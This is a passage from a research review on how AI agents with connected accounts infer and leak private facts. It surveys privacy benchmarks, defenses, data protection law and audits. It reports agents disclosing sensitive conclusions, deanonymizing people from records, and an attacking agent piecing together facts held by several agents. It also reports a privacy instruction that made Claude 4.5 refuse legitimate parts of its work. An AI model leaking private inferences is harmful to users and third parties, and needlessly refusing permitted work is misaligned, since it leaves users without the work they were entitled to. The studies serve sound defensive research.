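Language models can often explain such norms and still fail to follow them. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through 240 steps of everyday work and found 87 privacy failures. In 67 of them the agent had completed the user's task, so a user who looked only at the result might not have noticed the failure. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) describe similar mistakes by agents that operate ordinary apps. These agents copy private items that sit next to the right one on the screen, and they respond to vague requests by sending far too much.

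Staab and colleagues designed PrivacyFlow to prevent such failures. Before the agent acts, the system rates the sensitivity of the data it plans to use and traces where each item came from and why it exists. It then models what the recipient already knows and simulates what they could infer from the message. If the remaining risk is too high for the benefit, the system removes details, blocks the message or asks the user.

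Staab and colleagues tested PrivacyFlow on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. Without it, six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. This is close to the 10% to 51% expected for six-task sequences if the risk in each task were independent. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model, and the agents could still do most of their work. A simple instruction to protect privacy changed the success rate on individual tasks by at most 3.2 points.

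Language models wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and each sequence contained only a few sensitive facts. Staab and colleagues also made sure the agent could complete every task without a leak, which may not be possible with real requests. The improvement is still large, and the test covers messages that omit a secret but include enough for the recipient to deduce it, which a filter on outgoing text would miss.

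Simulating what a recipient could infer is also a review of inferences, but a much smaller one, because it covers one message and one recipient instead of everything the agent could conclude from its sources. It can still miss what the recipient learns by combining the message with facts the system doesn't know they have.

A control on outputs also has to cover the requests an agent sends to outside tools. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found that three older models put unnecessary sensitive data into 81% to 88% of their tool calls, and into 36% to 76% when told to protect privacy. The paper's program rewrites each call before it is sent. For example, it might replace a home address with a city in a weather forecast request. On 307 calls, this cut the paper's measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and all the rewritten calls remained valid for the tools.

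Palumbo and colleagues' later version gives an example of combining rules with a language model. A manager's agent asks Alex's personal agent whether Alex is free this week. The first reply mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with Alex's parents and stress about a failed pitch. A rule forbids giving reasons for being unavailable, and the monitor uses a language model to decide whether the reply breaks it. The monitor blocks the reply, and Alex's agent writes a new one without access to the original records, so it can only take details out. The new reply still tells the manager which days Alex is free. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the private information gets through if the language model overlooks a cleverly worded reason.

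### Conclusions that the agent keeps

Monteiro and colleagues studied what people want done with the conclusions a chatbot draws about them. They built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users then rated 215 inferences about themselves.

On average, the participants felt more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or gave a distorted picture. Others were correct, but the participant wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's own company doing so. Some wanted a control to stop the system from drawing certain inferences, while others wanted to correct or delete stored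 ones or limit who could receive them.

People who agree to upload their chat history for a study may worry less about privacy than most. A chat history also consists mainly of what someone chose to type, while bank records and mailboxes contain much that the user never decided to tell an assistant, including facts about other people, who had no say in the study.

Deleting a stored conclusion does not stop the agent from drawing it again while the sources remain connected. The system could prevent this by keeping a list of forbidden conclusions, but then it would still be storing the sensitive conclusion. Conclusions may also stay in memory after a user disconnects the source they came from. Links between conclusions and evidence, like those in Monteiro and colleagues' tool, would show which ones to remove.

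### Purpose limits in data protection law

Laws can restrict what organizations do with personal data without specifying what they might infer from it. In the UK, an organization needs a clear purpose for using personal data and may use only what that purpose requires. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, applies them to agents in *Data protection and privacy risks*. Organizations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and they remain responsible for what the agent does with it.

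Software can enforce part of this. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to "Hippocratic databases", which tag data with its permitted purposes at collection and check every query against the tags. The paper proposes giving each requester the smallest part of a person's records that answers the request. For instance, a cardiologist checking for drug interactions would not receive notes from psychiatric sessions.

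Khanzadeh and colleagues don't guarantee anything about what the recipient infers afterward. A cardiologist has to see a patient's drug list to check for interactions, which justifies the access, but a cardiologist who sees lithium on the list will probably guess that the patient has bipolar disorder.

Purposes can also be too broad to limit anything. Kochar and colleagues note that companies often choose purposes such as "improving services", and would instead tie the limit to the task the user authorized. The ICO shares this concern but reports mixed views among the people it consulted. Some wanted users to choose in advance which data an agent could use for each purpose, while others thought agents need wide access to learn and to give personal results.

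The ICO's advice on sensitive inferences still requires review. UK law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes health, religion and sexual orientation. The ICO tells organizations to assess whether their agent could infer and use such data, even if the agent's purpose is unrelated. If so, they need a legal basis and must make people aware of the possibility, or they could restrict the agent's ability to draw the inference. To make that assessment, an organization has to test its sources against a list of protected conclusions, as the second camp recommends, though the law provides part of the list.

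### What strict limits cost

People connect their accounts so that an agent will combine the data in them. An assistant that isn't allowed to use the calendar and the mailbox together can't warn someone that a flight clashes with a meeting. Every control makes an agent less useful in some way. PRISM's agents failed some tasks, labels block harmless reports, and PrivacyFlow completes more authorized tasks when it asks the user for help, which leaves the user with some of the work.

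Limiting an agent's data may reduce its usefulness less as models improve. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searched for the least information that a prompt could contain while the answer remained useful. People could leave out much of what they share, and they could leave out more with stronger models than with weaker ones. But those experiments concerned details in prompts. If the task is to compare two private sources, even a stronger model needs both.

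A more fundamental objection is that someone still has to decide which combinations or disclosures are unacceptable. Under a strict default, nothing based on a private source may leave without approval, so nobody has to make a list. But the user must then approve every expense report and every reply to the dentist. Kochar and colleagues observe that web pages have trained people to click "agree" without thinking, and a user who receives ten approval requests a day will probably do the same. Each standing exception reduces the number of requests, but whoever writes it has to judge what the released data could reveal when combined with everything else the recipient has.

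Designers can't borrow a complete solution from databases either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found that query auditing and added noise do not carry over directly to agents. The review draws on 89 sources to set out seven requirements for authorizing agents, and it names one of them, a bound on aggregation, as one of two main gaps that remain open. Some older ideas do carry over. PCAS enforces a rule from the 1970s that stops anyone with a high security clearance from writing to someone with a lower one, and the rule works as well for an agent as for a clerk. But agents have no equivalent yet of the privacy budget, which lets a statistician state the most that twenty releases could reveal about a person. Nobody can state the most that an agent could learn about its user's health from twenty connected accounts.

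## Evidence on whether agents draw cross-source inferences

The three camps disagree partly about facts. If agents rarely drew cross-source inferences, there would be little to review or control. If they drew them often, but an agent with twenty sources drew hardly more than an agent with five, the doubling of combinations would matter much less than the first camp fears. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether agents draw these inferences, mostly on invented data, but have done much less to test whether agents draw more of them as sources are added.

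### How TOP-Bench works

The most direct test is TOP-Bench, a benchmark Qiao and colleagues introduced with the expense report example. Each of its 1,000 invented cases meets their three conditions for a sensitive cross-source inference.

They built each case backward from a sensitive conclusion based on privacy laws and policies. They split the conclusion into two to five fragments and hid each one in the output of a different tool, next to information that an ordinary task would need. They then added unrelated tools to bring the total to six, and wrote a user request that required every tool with a fragment but didn't ask for the conclusion. A judge model checked that no single output supported the conclusion and that the fragments together did.

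The agent sees the request and a description of each tool, then chooses which tools to use. It receives stored outputs from those tools and writes its answer. One model judges whether the answer completes the task and whether it states or clearly implies the sensitive conclusion, and a second model reviews those verdicts. People who checked a random 30% of the benchmark agreed with the verdicts on answers about 90% of the time.

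In one case, a worker asks the agent to confirm that two records belong to the same support workflow. The first record contains a coded marker, and the second contains the legend for it. Together they reveal that someone's network trace contains addressing signals. GPT-5.4 confirmed the match without decoding the marker. Qwen3-32B decoded it in its answer, which counted as a leak.

This inference is very different from guessing that someone is looking for a job, because it only requires looking up an item from one record in the other, and few people would mind the conclusion much. Of the 65 reasoning patterns that Qiao and colleagues used to design cases, 14 involve this kind of lookup, while only three involve behavior that accumulates gradually.

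### Leakage by number of sources

The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Leakage rates varied little between models, from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Sources needed | Tasks completed | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

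The rise in leakage doesn't measure the growth that the first camp predicts. Every case has exactly one designated conclusion, so the benchmark can't show whether five sources support more conclusions than two. Every case also offers six tools, regardless of how many matter. The five-source cases have different tasks and conclusions from the two-source cases, rather than being the same cases with three more sources connected.

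Each additional source also contained something the agent needed for its answer. An answer that has to cover five sources contains more information than one that covers two, so there are more opportunities for it to include the conclusion. Most of the rise, 12.2 of the 14.7 percentage points, occurs between two sources and three.

Leakage did not fall as the number of sources rose, which counts against the reassuring idea that agents would find it too hard to combine many sources. However, these fragments were written to fit together, and the request led the agent to all of them.

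Qiao and colleagues also tested two models with the unrelated tools removed. The leakage rate was 85.5% with only the necessary tools and 85.9% with all six. But the agents had mostly ignored the unrelated tools anyway, choosing exactly the right ones in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the number of sources needed. The comparison therefore shows little about an agent that reads more than its task requires.

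Two further checks used less artificial cases. Leakage was still 82.3% in the one-third of cases whose answers had the fewest obvious words to copy from the sources. It was 85.5% when the agent chose its tools one at a time and read each output before choosing the next.

### Reasoning, instructions and training

Those results come from models with their reasoning mode switched off. Qiao and colleagues reran four of the models with it on, and average leakage in the final answer fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. The models may have used some of the extra reasoning to notice that the conclusion was private. They also wrote the conclusion in their visible reasoning in 82.4% of runs. It appeared in the answer, the reasoning or both in 3,697 of 4,000 runs (92%), which is probably a better measure of how often these models made the connection.

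Instructions to protect privacy reduced leakage a little. Qiao and colleagues tested three, which respectively told the agent to include only what the task needed, to share only what suited the recipient and purpose, and to follow privacy law and policy. With reasoning off, leakage stayed between 86.7% and 88.0%. With reasoning on, it fell to between 69.8% and 73.3%. The instruction with the lowest leakage also reduced task completion from 97.9% to 94.2%.

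Training reduced leakage more than the three instructions did, though most cases still leaked. The method, TOP-Align, first trains a model on answers that complete the task without the sensitive conclusion, then trains it to prefer good answers over flawed ones in pairs. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way and tested it on 500 new cases with reasoning off. Leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, while with the instructions it was between 74.0% and 75.2%. The trained model still completed 97.4% of the tasks. The new cases were built with the same procedure as the training cases, so the improvement could be smaller on real requests.

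### What a recipient can work out

The models in TOP-Bench are older than the best ones of late 2026, which are more careful about what they state outright. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models leaked private facts indirectly. Each model had memories about an invented user, including three records that pointed to a sensitive fact such as diabetes, pregnancy or low income. It then answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. A separate model read only the reply and guessed what was private about the user.

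A reply might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It never mentions diabetes, but the person arranging the trip can guess the diagnosis. Huang and colleagues counted only cases where the agent could finish the task without using the sensitive records. They also subtracted the rate at which the recipient made the same guess when the agent had never seen those records.

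When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. The recipient still identified it within three guesses in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 27.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 37.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. A case counted as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the fact away, so the risk from a single reply is lower.

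Without the privacy instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high hardly helped keep the recipient from guessing the fact. The rate at which the model named the fact fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the recipient's first guess was still right in 35.4% of cases, down from 42.2%.

Most of the records named the condition, so the agent often had nothing to infer. Huang and colleagues therefore removed the condition names and left the surrounding details, such as insulin and glucose monitors in a list of tax deductions. With the privacy instruction, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, almost the same as the 21.0% with the names included. The agent had apparently used the details to work out what the user needed. But a single record could be enough for that inference, so the experiment doesn't show how much agents gain from combining sources.

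### Facts split among several agents

A company might give each department its own agent, so that no agent can read everything. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), an attacking agent tries to combine the information that such agents hold separately. One agent might hold the name for each customer number, another each customer's purchases, and a third the conditions for which each customer has made insurance claims. An attacker that queries all three could learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test.

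The study has 119 scenarios, with both sensitive and harmless conclusions to reach. The attacker, running on Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for each one and questioned the other agents in turn. Patil and colleagues describe the result as close to an upper limit on leakage, because a real attacker would first have to work out whom to ask and what to ask for. The limit applies to this attacker, though, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes following the plan.

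When the defending agents only reasoned step by step about each question, the questioner failed to reach the sensitive conclusion in 31.1% of cases against Qwen3-32B, 34.1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% against GPT-5. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not block sensitive conclusions any more often than harmless ones. Against Qwen3-32B, the questioner reached 68.9% of both. Each agent saw only its own table, so answers that led to a sensitive conclusion looked as harmless as the others.

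Patil and colleagues then gave the defenders more information and better procedures. Every defense in the table had a list of the combinations to protect and a record of earlier questions. "Blocked" is the share of sensitive conclusions the attacker failed to reach, and "allowed" is the share of harmless ones it reached.

| Defense | Qwen3-32B: blocked / allowed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: blocked / allowed | GPT-5: blocked / allowed |
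|---|---|---|---|
| List and record only | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| One agent votes several times | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Agents pool their records and vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The weaker models couldn't use the list well until they also had a procedure, either thinking about the questioner or voting. GPT-5 needed only the list and the record. Pooling records lets agents notice a dangerous combination that none of them could see alone, and agents that pooled records also blocked fewer harmless requests. But the gain from pooling itself is uncertain, because a single Qwen3-32B agent that voted several times did as well as the agents that pooled records if blocking and allowing count equally.

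All the successful defenses depended on someone listing the sensitive combinations in advance, as the second camp recommends. Patil and colleagues did not compare scenarios by how many agents held a piece of the answer, so their results don't show whether leaks become more common as that number grows.

### Linking records when nobody asked

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces InferLink, a benchmark that tests whether agents accidentally make the connection that an attacker would make deliberately. Each case has two tables of ten people, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share some columns, but no single column is enough to identify that person.

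Ko and colleagues kept each pair of tables the same and changed the request to the agent. One version asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Another asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables, and a third tells it whom to look for. The table shows how often each model identified the right person, averaged over 60 pairs of tables.

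| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a business question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The 77% for Claude 4.5 is the clearest evidence here that an agent can draw a cross-source inference without being asked. GPT-5 completed 87% of the business tasks but identified the person in only 13% of cases, so the tasks rarely required identification, even though matching reviewers to buyers is a sensible way to find out whether reviewers spend more. How often an agent makes such links seems to depend heavily on which model it uses.

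The kind of data had a less consistent effect. Some cases used personal traits such as how often someone asks for refunds, some used times and places, and some used both. Mixing the two kinds did not reliably make people easier to identify. When GPT-5 answered business questions, it identified three of 20 people from personal traits, five from times and places, and none from the mixed data.

An explicit instruction to protect people's identities worked much better here than the general privacy instructions did in TOP-Bench. With this instruction, all three models made the link in at most 7% of cases on business questions, and task completion fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Avoiding one named inference may be easier for agents than judging which conclusions are too private. The instruction interfered more with tasks where the user had a particular person in mind. Claude 4.5's completion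 rate on these tasks fell from 99% to 45% because it also refused legitimate parts of the work.

Ko and colleagues also gave an agent with web access real records from which names had been removed. It identified 10 people from 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, six scientists from interviews about their use of AI, and one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations. The team could confirm each identification, but had chosen the material because it was rich in clues. The 40 search histories came from a pool of about 1.6 million, and the ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people. The results show that agents can identify people from such records, but they don't measure how often agents would succeed with ordinary ones.

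### Inferences about real people

Few experiments draw inferences from people's real private data and then ask those people whether the inferences are true. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, in which 465 people in the United States installed an app, Priva-See, on their own phones. They gave it access to their contacts, current location, calendar and at least ten photos, plus reminders on iPhones. The app showed each person five inferences about themselves or people close to them.

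The participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They rated 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate and were neutral about the rest. About 8.5% of the inferences concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health. One inference correctly stated that the user had ADHD and named the medication.

A 48.8% accuracy rate is hard to judge without knowing how often an app could be right by guessing. One inference described the user as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probably with dependents, which fits many Americans. And 23.9% of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them", which makes those inferences more likely to be true. Radway and colleagues point out that their system used open models that were already old in 2026, looked at only ten photos, and had about three minutes to process each person's data. A company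 with newer models and more data could probably do better.

Priva-See also can't show what an app gains from combining sources. Its models drafted inferences from each type of data separately, and another step then picked the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. A conclusion that needed both the calendar and the contacts would have had little chance to appear. The app still found medical conditions, even though its method resembles a source-by-source review.

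Chen and colleagues let their agent combine sources, but on the public web instead of in connected accounts. The agent found about 68 facts on each of 30 volunteers, who confirmed 92% of the facts about them. From one volunteer's posts about cafes, weekend trips and restaurants, it inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer said these were correct and was shocked, because no single source contained them. The 92% also includes facts that a page stated outright, so it isn't the accuracy rate for inferences that combine sources.

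In a separate test on 30 researchers, human experts consulted an average of 14.6 pages per person and reported 15.4 facts. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, used 12.8 pages and reported 95.9 facts. The experts may have left out facts they considered trivial. Even so, the number of conclusions seems to depend at least as much on who reads the sources as on the number of sources.

### More data about the same person

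Two experiments come closer to measuring how inferences grow with data, because they give an agent more and more data about the same people. Ko and colleagues revisited a well-known attack on movie ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave the agent a few slightly altered ratings from one user, and it had to find that user's full record among 1,000.

| Ratings known | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
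|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Success rises quickly and then levels off because there is only one thing to find out. The extra ratings come from a single source, so the curve shows how success changes with the number of data points, not the number of connected accounts.

The other experiment tracks many conclusions at once. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US census records, such as age, income and disability. Each user had 80 conversations with a support agent. After every fifth conversation, a model read summaries of all the conversations so far and tried to infer the 24 attributes.

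The experiment compared agents that could consult their summaries while talking to the user with agents that couldn't. The system kept summaries in both versions and used them for the test. By the later conversations, the agents with this access had produced more revealing records, and the gap generally widened as the conversations continued. Kaneko and colleagues traced this to a loop in which the agent mentions something it has gathered about the user, the user confirms it or lets it pass, and the next summary records it more firmly.

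They tested the loop by removing the agent's mentions of some attributes between conversations 41 and 50. During that period, the model newly inferred 96 of every 1,000 attributes whose mentions they left in, and 58 of every 1,000 whose mentions they removed. The agents were therefore still learning after 40 conversations, partly from their own earlier remarks. A count of connected sources would miss this growth, since the number of sources never changed.

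### The missing experiment

None of these studies connects sources to an agent one at a time and counts the new correct inferences. That experiment would address the dispute over growth much more directly than any existing benchmark.

A study could start with 100 volunteers who each have six accounts, such as a mailbox, a calendar, contacts, a bank record, a location history and a search history. The researchers would connect each volunteer's accounts in a random order, so that each kind of source sometimes came first and sometimes last. Before the first connection and after every connection, the agent would answer a fixed list of questions about the volunteer and then add any other conclusions it could draw. The volunteer would mark every conclusion true or false. This would take seven rounds per volunteer, or 700 in all.

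The round with nothing connected would show how much the agent could guess. For each new correct conclusion, the researchers would remove sources one at a time to find a minimal set that supports it. They would also need to separate the effect of the number of sources from that of the amount of data, perhaps by comparing three months of records from six accounts with six months from three. They should repeat the experiment with ordinary tasks in place of questions, since an agent may be able to infer far more than it actually infers when asked to file expenses.

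How many new inferences each added source brings would help distinguish the camps' predictions. The table shows these numbers under the simplifying assumption that every combination of sources up to a certain size supports one distinct cross-source inference.

| Source connected | If only pairs matter | If pairs and triples matter | If every combination matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
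| Third | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Fifth | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Sixth | 5 | 15 | 31 |

The predictions differ widely by the sixth source. Real combinations won't each support exactly one inference, but researchers could still see whether the number of inferences each new source adds grows steadily, accelerates or shrinks, as it would if later accounts mostly repeated earlier ones. Six accounts might be too few to show a ceiling at five or six sources, so a larger version would need people with many more accounts.

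Privacy is the main practical obstacle. Volunteers would have to let researchers process most of their digital lives, including messages from people who never agreed to take part. Radway and colleagues show that part of this is feasible. Their system deleted each person's raw data after drawing the inferences, and the participants checked the results themselves. Researchers could also invent people with consistent sets of records, but they would then have to decide in advance how the sources relate to one another, which is what they are trying to find out.

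### Do more sources correct false inferences or multiply them?

Additional sources can correct a mistaken inference or reinforce it. If an agent wrongly suspects that someone is job-hunting, their work mailbox might show that they are actually hiring, but it might also contain another innocent message that looks suspicious.

Most of the benchmarks can't settle the question because the conclusion they test for is always true. Every TOP-Bench case contains the sensitive fact, and every InferLink case contains one person who appears in both tables. Neither benchmark includes decoys, such as a user who meets a recruiter for some other reason, so an agent that jumped to conclusions would score as very capable.

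Priva-See counted false inferences, many of which another source might have fixed. A third of the errors that participants explained were wrong assumptions about income, often based on the neighborhood. Another 18.7% had the timing wrong, and 11.9% were true of someone else. One participant wrote, "My husband has a moderately high income. I do not." A bank record could have corrected that inference, but only if the system had read the two sources together. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences about them but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones.

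Drawing more conclusions can also mean making more mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' test on researchers, the agent reported 100.7 facts per person with GPT-4.1 and 95.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its accuracy was 79.2% with GPT-4.1 and 93.1% with Gemini, or about 21 errors per person compared with about seven.

Memory had mixed effects in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations. Most of its benefit came from making the model's answers more accurate, not more frequent. Few of the values the agent carried forward from earlier conversations were wrong, but users often didn't correct the wrong ones, and the system recorded and inferred them again. Refusing to discuss a subject didn't help users, because the model tended to treat a refusal as a sign that they had something to hide. After users declined to talk about health insurance, the model's answers became more accurate for people without insurance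 and less accurate for people who had it.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on how an agent weighs evidence. Suppose each source independently has a 50% chance of containing a sign of a job search if the user is looking for a job, and a 10% chance if not. Suppose also that the agent labels the user a job-hunter once it finds a certain number of signs.

| Signs required | Job-hunters correctly labeled | Others wrongly labeled |
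|---|---|---|
| 3 from 4 sources | 31% | 0.4% |
| 3 from 20 sources | Over 99.9% | 32% |
| 7 from 20 sources | 94% | 0.2% |

An agent that kept the same standard of evidence as it gained sources would wrongly label almost a third of the people who weren't looking for a job as job seekers. If one user in twenty were looking, about six of every seven people it labeled would be mislabeled. An agent that required more evidence as it gained sources would do better on both measures than it could with four sources. In effect, it would treat the lack of any sign of a job search in a source as evidence that the person wasn't looking.

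None of these studies measured which kind of agent a language model resembles when it reads twenty accounts. A model that searches for support for its first guess would behave more like the agent in the second row of the table. Memory could make even the strict rule unreliable, because an agent that wrote down a guess in March might count its own note as another sign in June.

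## Evidence on what audits of connected agents catch

To find out whether an agent has inferred that its user is job-hunting, a reviewer could read the agent's stored notes, its reasoning, its messages to other agents or the list of records it opened. Each of these provides different evidence about an inference.

| Where the auditor looks | What a finding shows | What can still happen if nothing turns up |
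|---|---|---|
| Data the agent acquired | The agent had the evidence | It infers the conclusion from data the task did need |
| Reasoning text | The agent drew the conclusion | It acts on a conclusion it never wrote down |
| Messages between agents | One agent passed on the conclusion or the evidence | Another agent combines several harmless messages |
| Memory | The conclusion could resurface later | The agent draws it again from the sources |
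| Final answer | The recipient could learn the conclusion | The agent keeps the conclusion and uses it elsewhere |

Researchers have measured what audits find in most of these places, but mainly for facts that a source states outright, such as a diagnosis in a patient's file. Lahjouji and Colaco found that existing work gave the least coverage to leaks from combined information and to inferences that build up over a session. Audits probably catch a smaller share of cross-source inferences than of stated facts, because no record states the inference and an auditor can't search for it directly.

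### Clean answers, leaking messages

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared agents' final answers with the messages and memory used to produce them. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, and the task needs three of them. A coordinating agent hands part of the task to a second agent, and passing on any unneeded private field counts as a leak. Five models produced 4,979 usable runs.

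| Place | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer contained no leak but a message or the memory did. These runs make up about 60% of those that leaked, though the paper describes the result as output audits missing 41.7% of violations. Checking memory identified no additional leaking runs, because every run with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the answer.

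Many of the missed leaks may never harm anyone. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that oversharing between two trusted agents violates data minimization but is a breach only if the data reaches someone unauthorized. They also ran each scenario with a single agent, and 43.2% of its final answers leaked private data. A company that switched from one agent to two could therefore find fewer leaks in its output audits while private data spread further inside the system.

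All five models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 3.3% of final answers and 28.1% of internal messages, while GPT-4o leaked in 17.2% of answers and 76.8% of messages. Half the scenarios included an attack, such as planted instructions, but messages leaked just as often without one. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. These leaks are more serious than leaks in internal messages because the data leaves the system, and an audit of final answers misses both.

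*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for single agents running somewhat newer models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Across 62 scenarios about an invented user, Emma, final outputs leaked in 24% to 40% of scenarios, depending on the model, but some step broke a privacy norm in 82% to 94%. Many of those violations came from Emma or a tool rather than the agent, as when Emma put too much in her request or a calendar tool returned a fertility appointment along with the meetings the agent needed. An audit that flagged every scenario with a violation would flag about nine in ten, which would give a reviewer little help in finding the ones that matter.

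### One run is not enough

The newest measurements come from Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, who tested 12 pairings of a model with agent software. The 936 tasks use eleven applications, including Gmail, Slack and a calendar. In one, a recruiting coordinator asks for a summary of job candidates for a hiring manager, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra includes a candidate's old misdemeanor. The audit covers what the agent sends or writes where the wrong person could read it. Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, and five of the pairings give the range:

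| Model and software | Tasks that leaked in the first run | Tasks that leaked in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

An auditor who ran each task once with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code would have found only 71% of the tasks that leaked at least once in five runs. The same model leaked more often in OpenClaw, so the results of auditing one setup don't apply to another.

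These rates overstate everyday leakage. Guo and colleagues reworded the instructions to encourage agents to overshare, for instance by asking for the source's exact wording, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. Software that searches for card numbers and similar patterns would miss most of these leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested pattern matching on 1,000 labeled passages and found that it caught 18% of the leaks. Adding a language model as judge raised that to 93%.

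### Auditing what the agent reads

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, audited an earlier step, when an agent acquires data. For each of 1,182 cases, they decided in advance which data the task needed and listed sensitive items outside that scope. An agent asked for two blood test results, for example, can request those two fields or the patient's whole record, which includes a home address and national ID number. Software then checks whether the tools returned any listed item.

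After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked it about a sensitive fact. The last column of the table shows how often the agent disclosed the fact even though the audit had found no excess data.

| Model | Tasks completed | Acquired excess data | Disclosed when asked | Disclosed, no excess data found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
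| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 28.5% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 46.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 19.4% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% | 33.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 25.4% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% | 11.8% |

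Agents that completed more tasks generally acquired more excess data. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations between agents, where models that shared more of what the task required also disclosed more private facts. An audit that ignores task completion can therefore make an agent look careful when it is only failing or refusing tasks. One exception to the pattern is GPT-5.1, which completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but acquired excess data less than half as often.

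The last column averages 13%. In those cases the agent may have taken a hint from the question, guessed, or inferred the fact from data it was allowed to read. So a clean acquisition record doesn't show that an agent can't reach a sensitive conclusion.

One group of cases tests inference directly. In one, a retailer's assistant needs only a customer's loyalty points and delivery status, but it also retrieves a purchase list that includes prenatal vitamins and baby furniture. The audit flags the purchases as evidence of a pregnancy, and a separate judge checks whether the agent states that conclusion. When asked, agents disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 53.3% of these cases, the highest rate for any group. If the task had required the purchase list, Zhang and colleagues would not have counted reading it as a violation. By that standard, most runs in Qiao and colleagues' benchmark would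 pass, because the agents usually opened only the sources their tasks required and then disclosed what those sources together implied.

### An auditor that works alongside the agent

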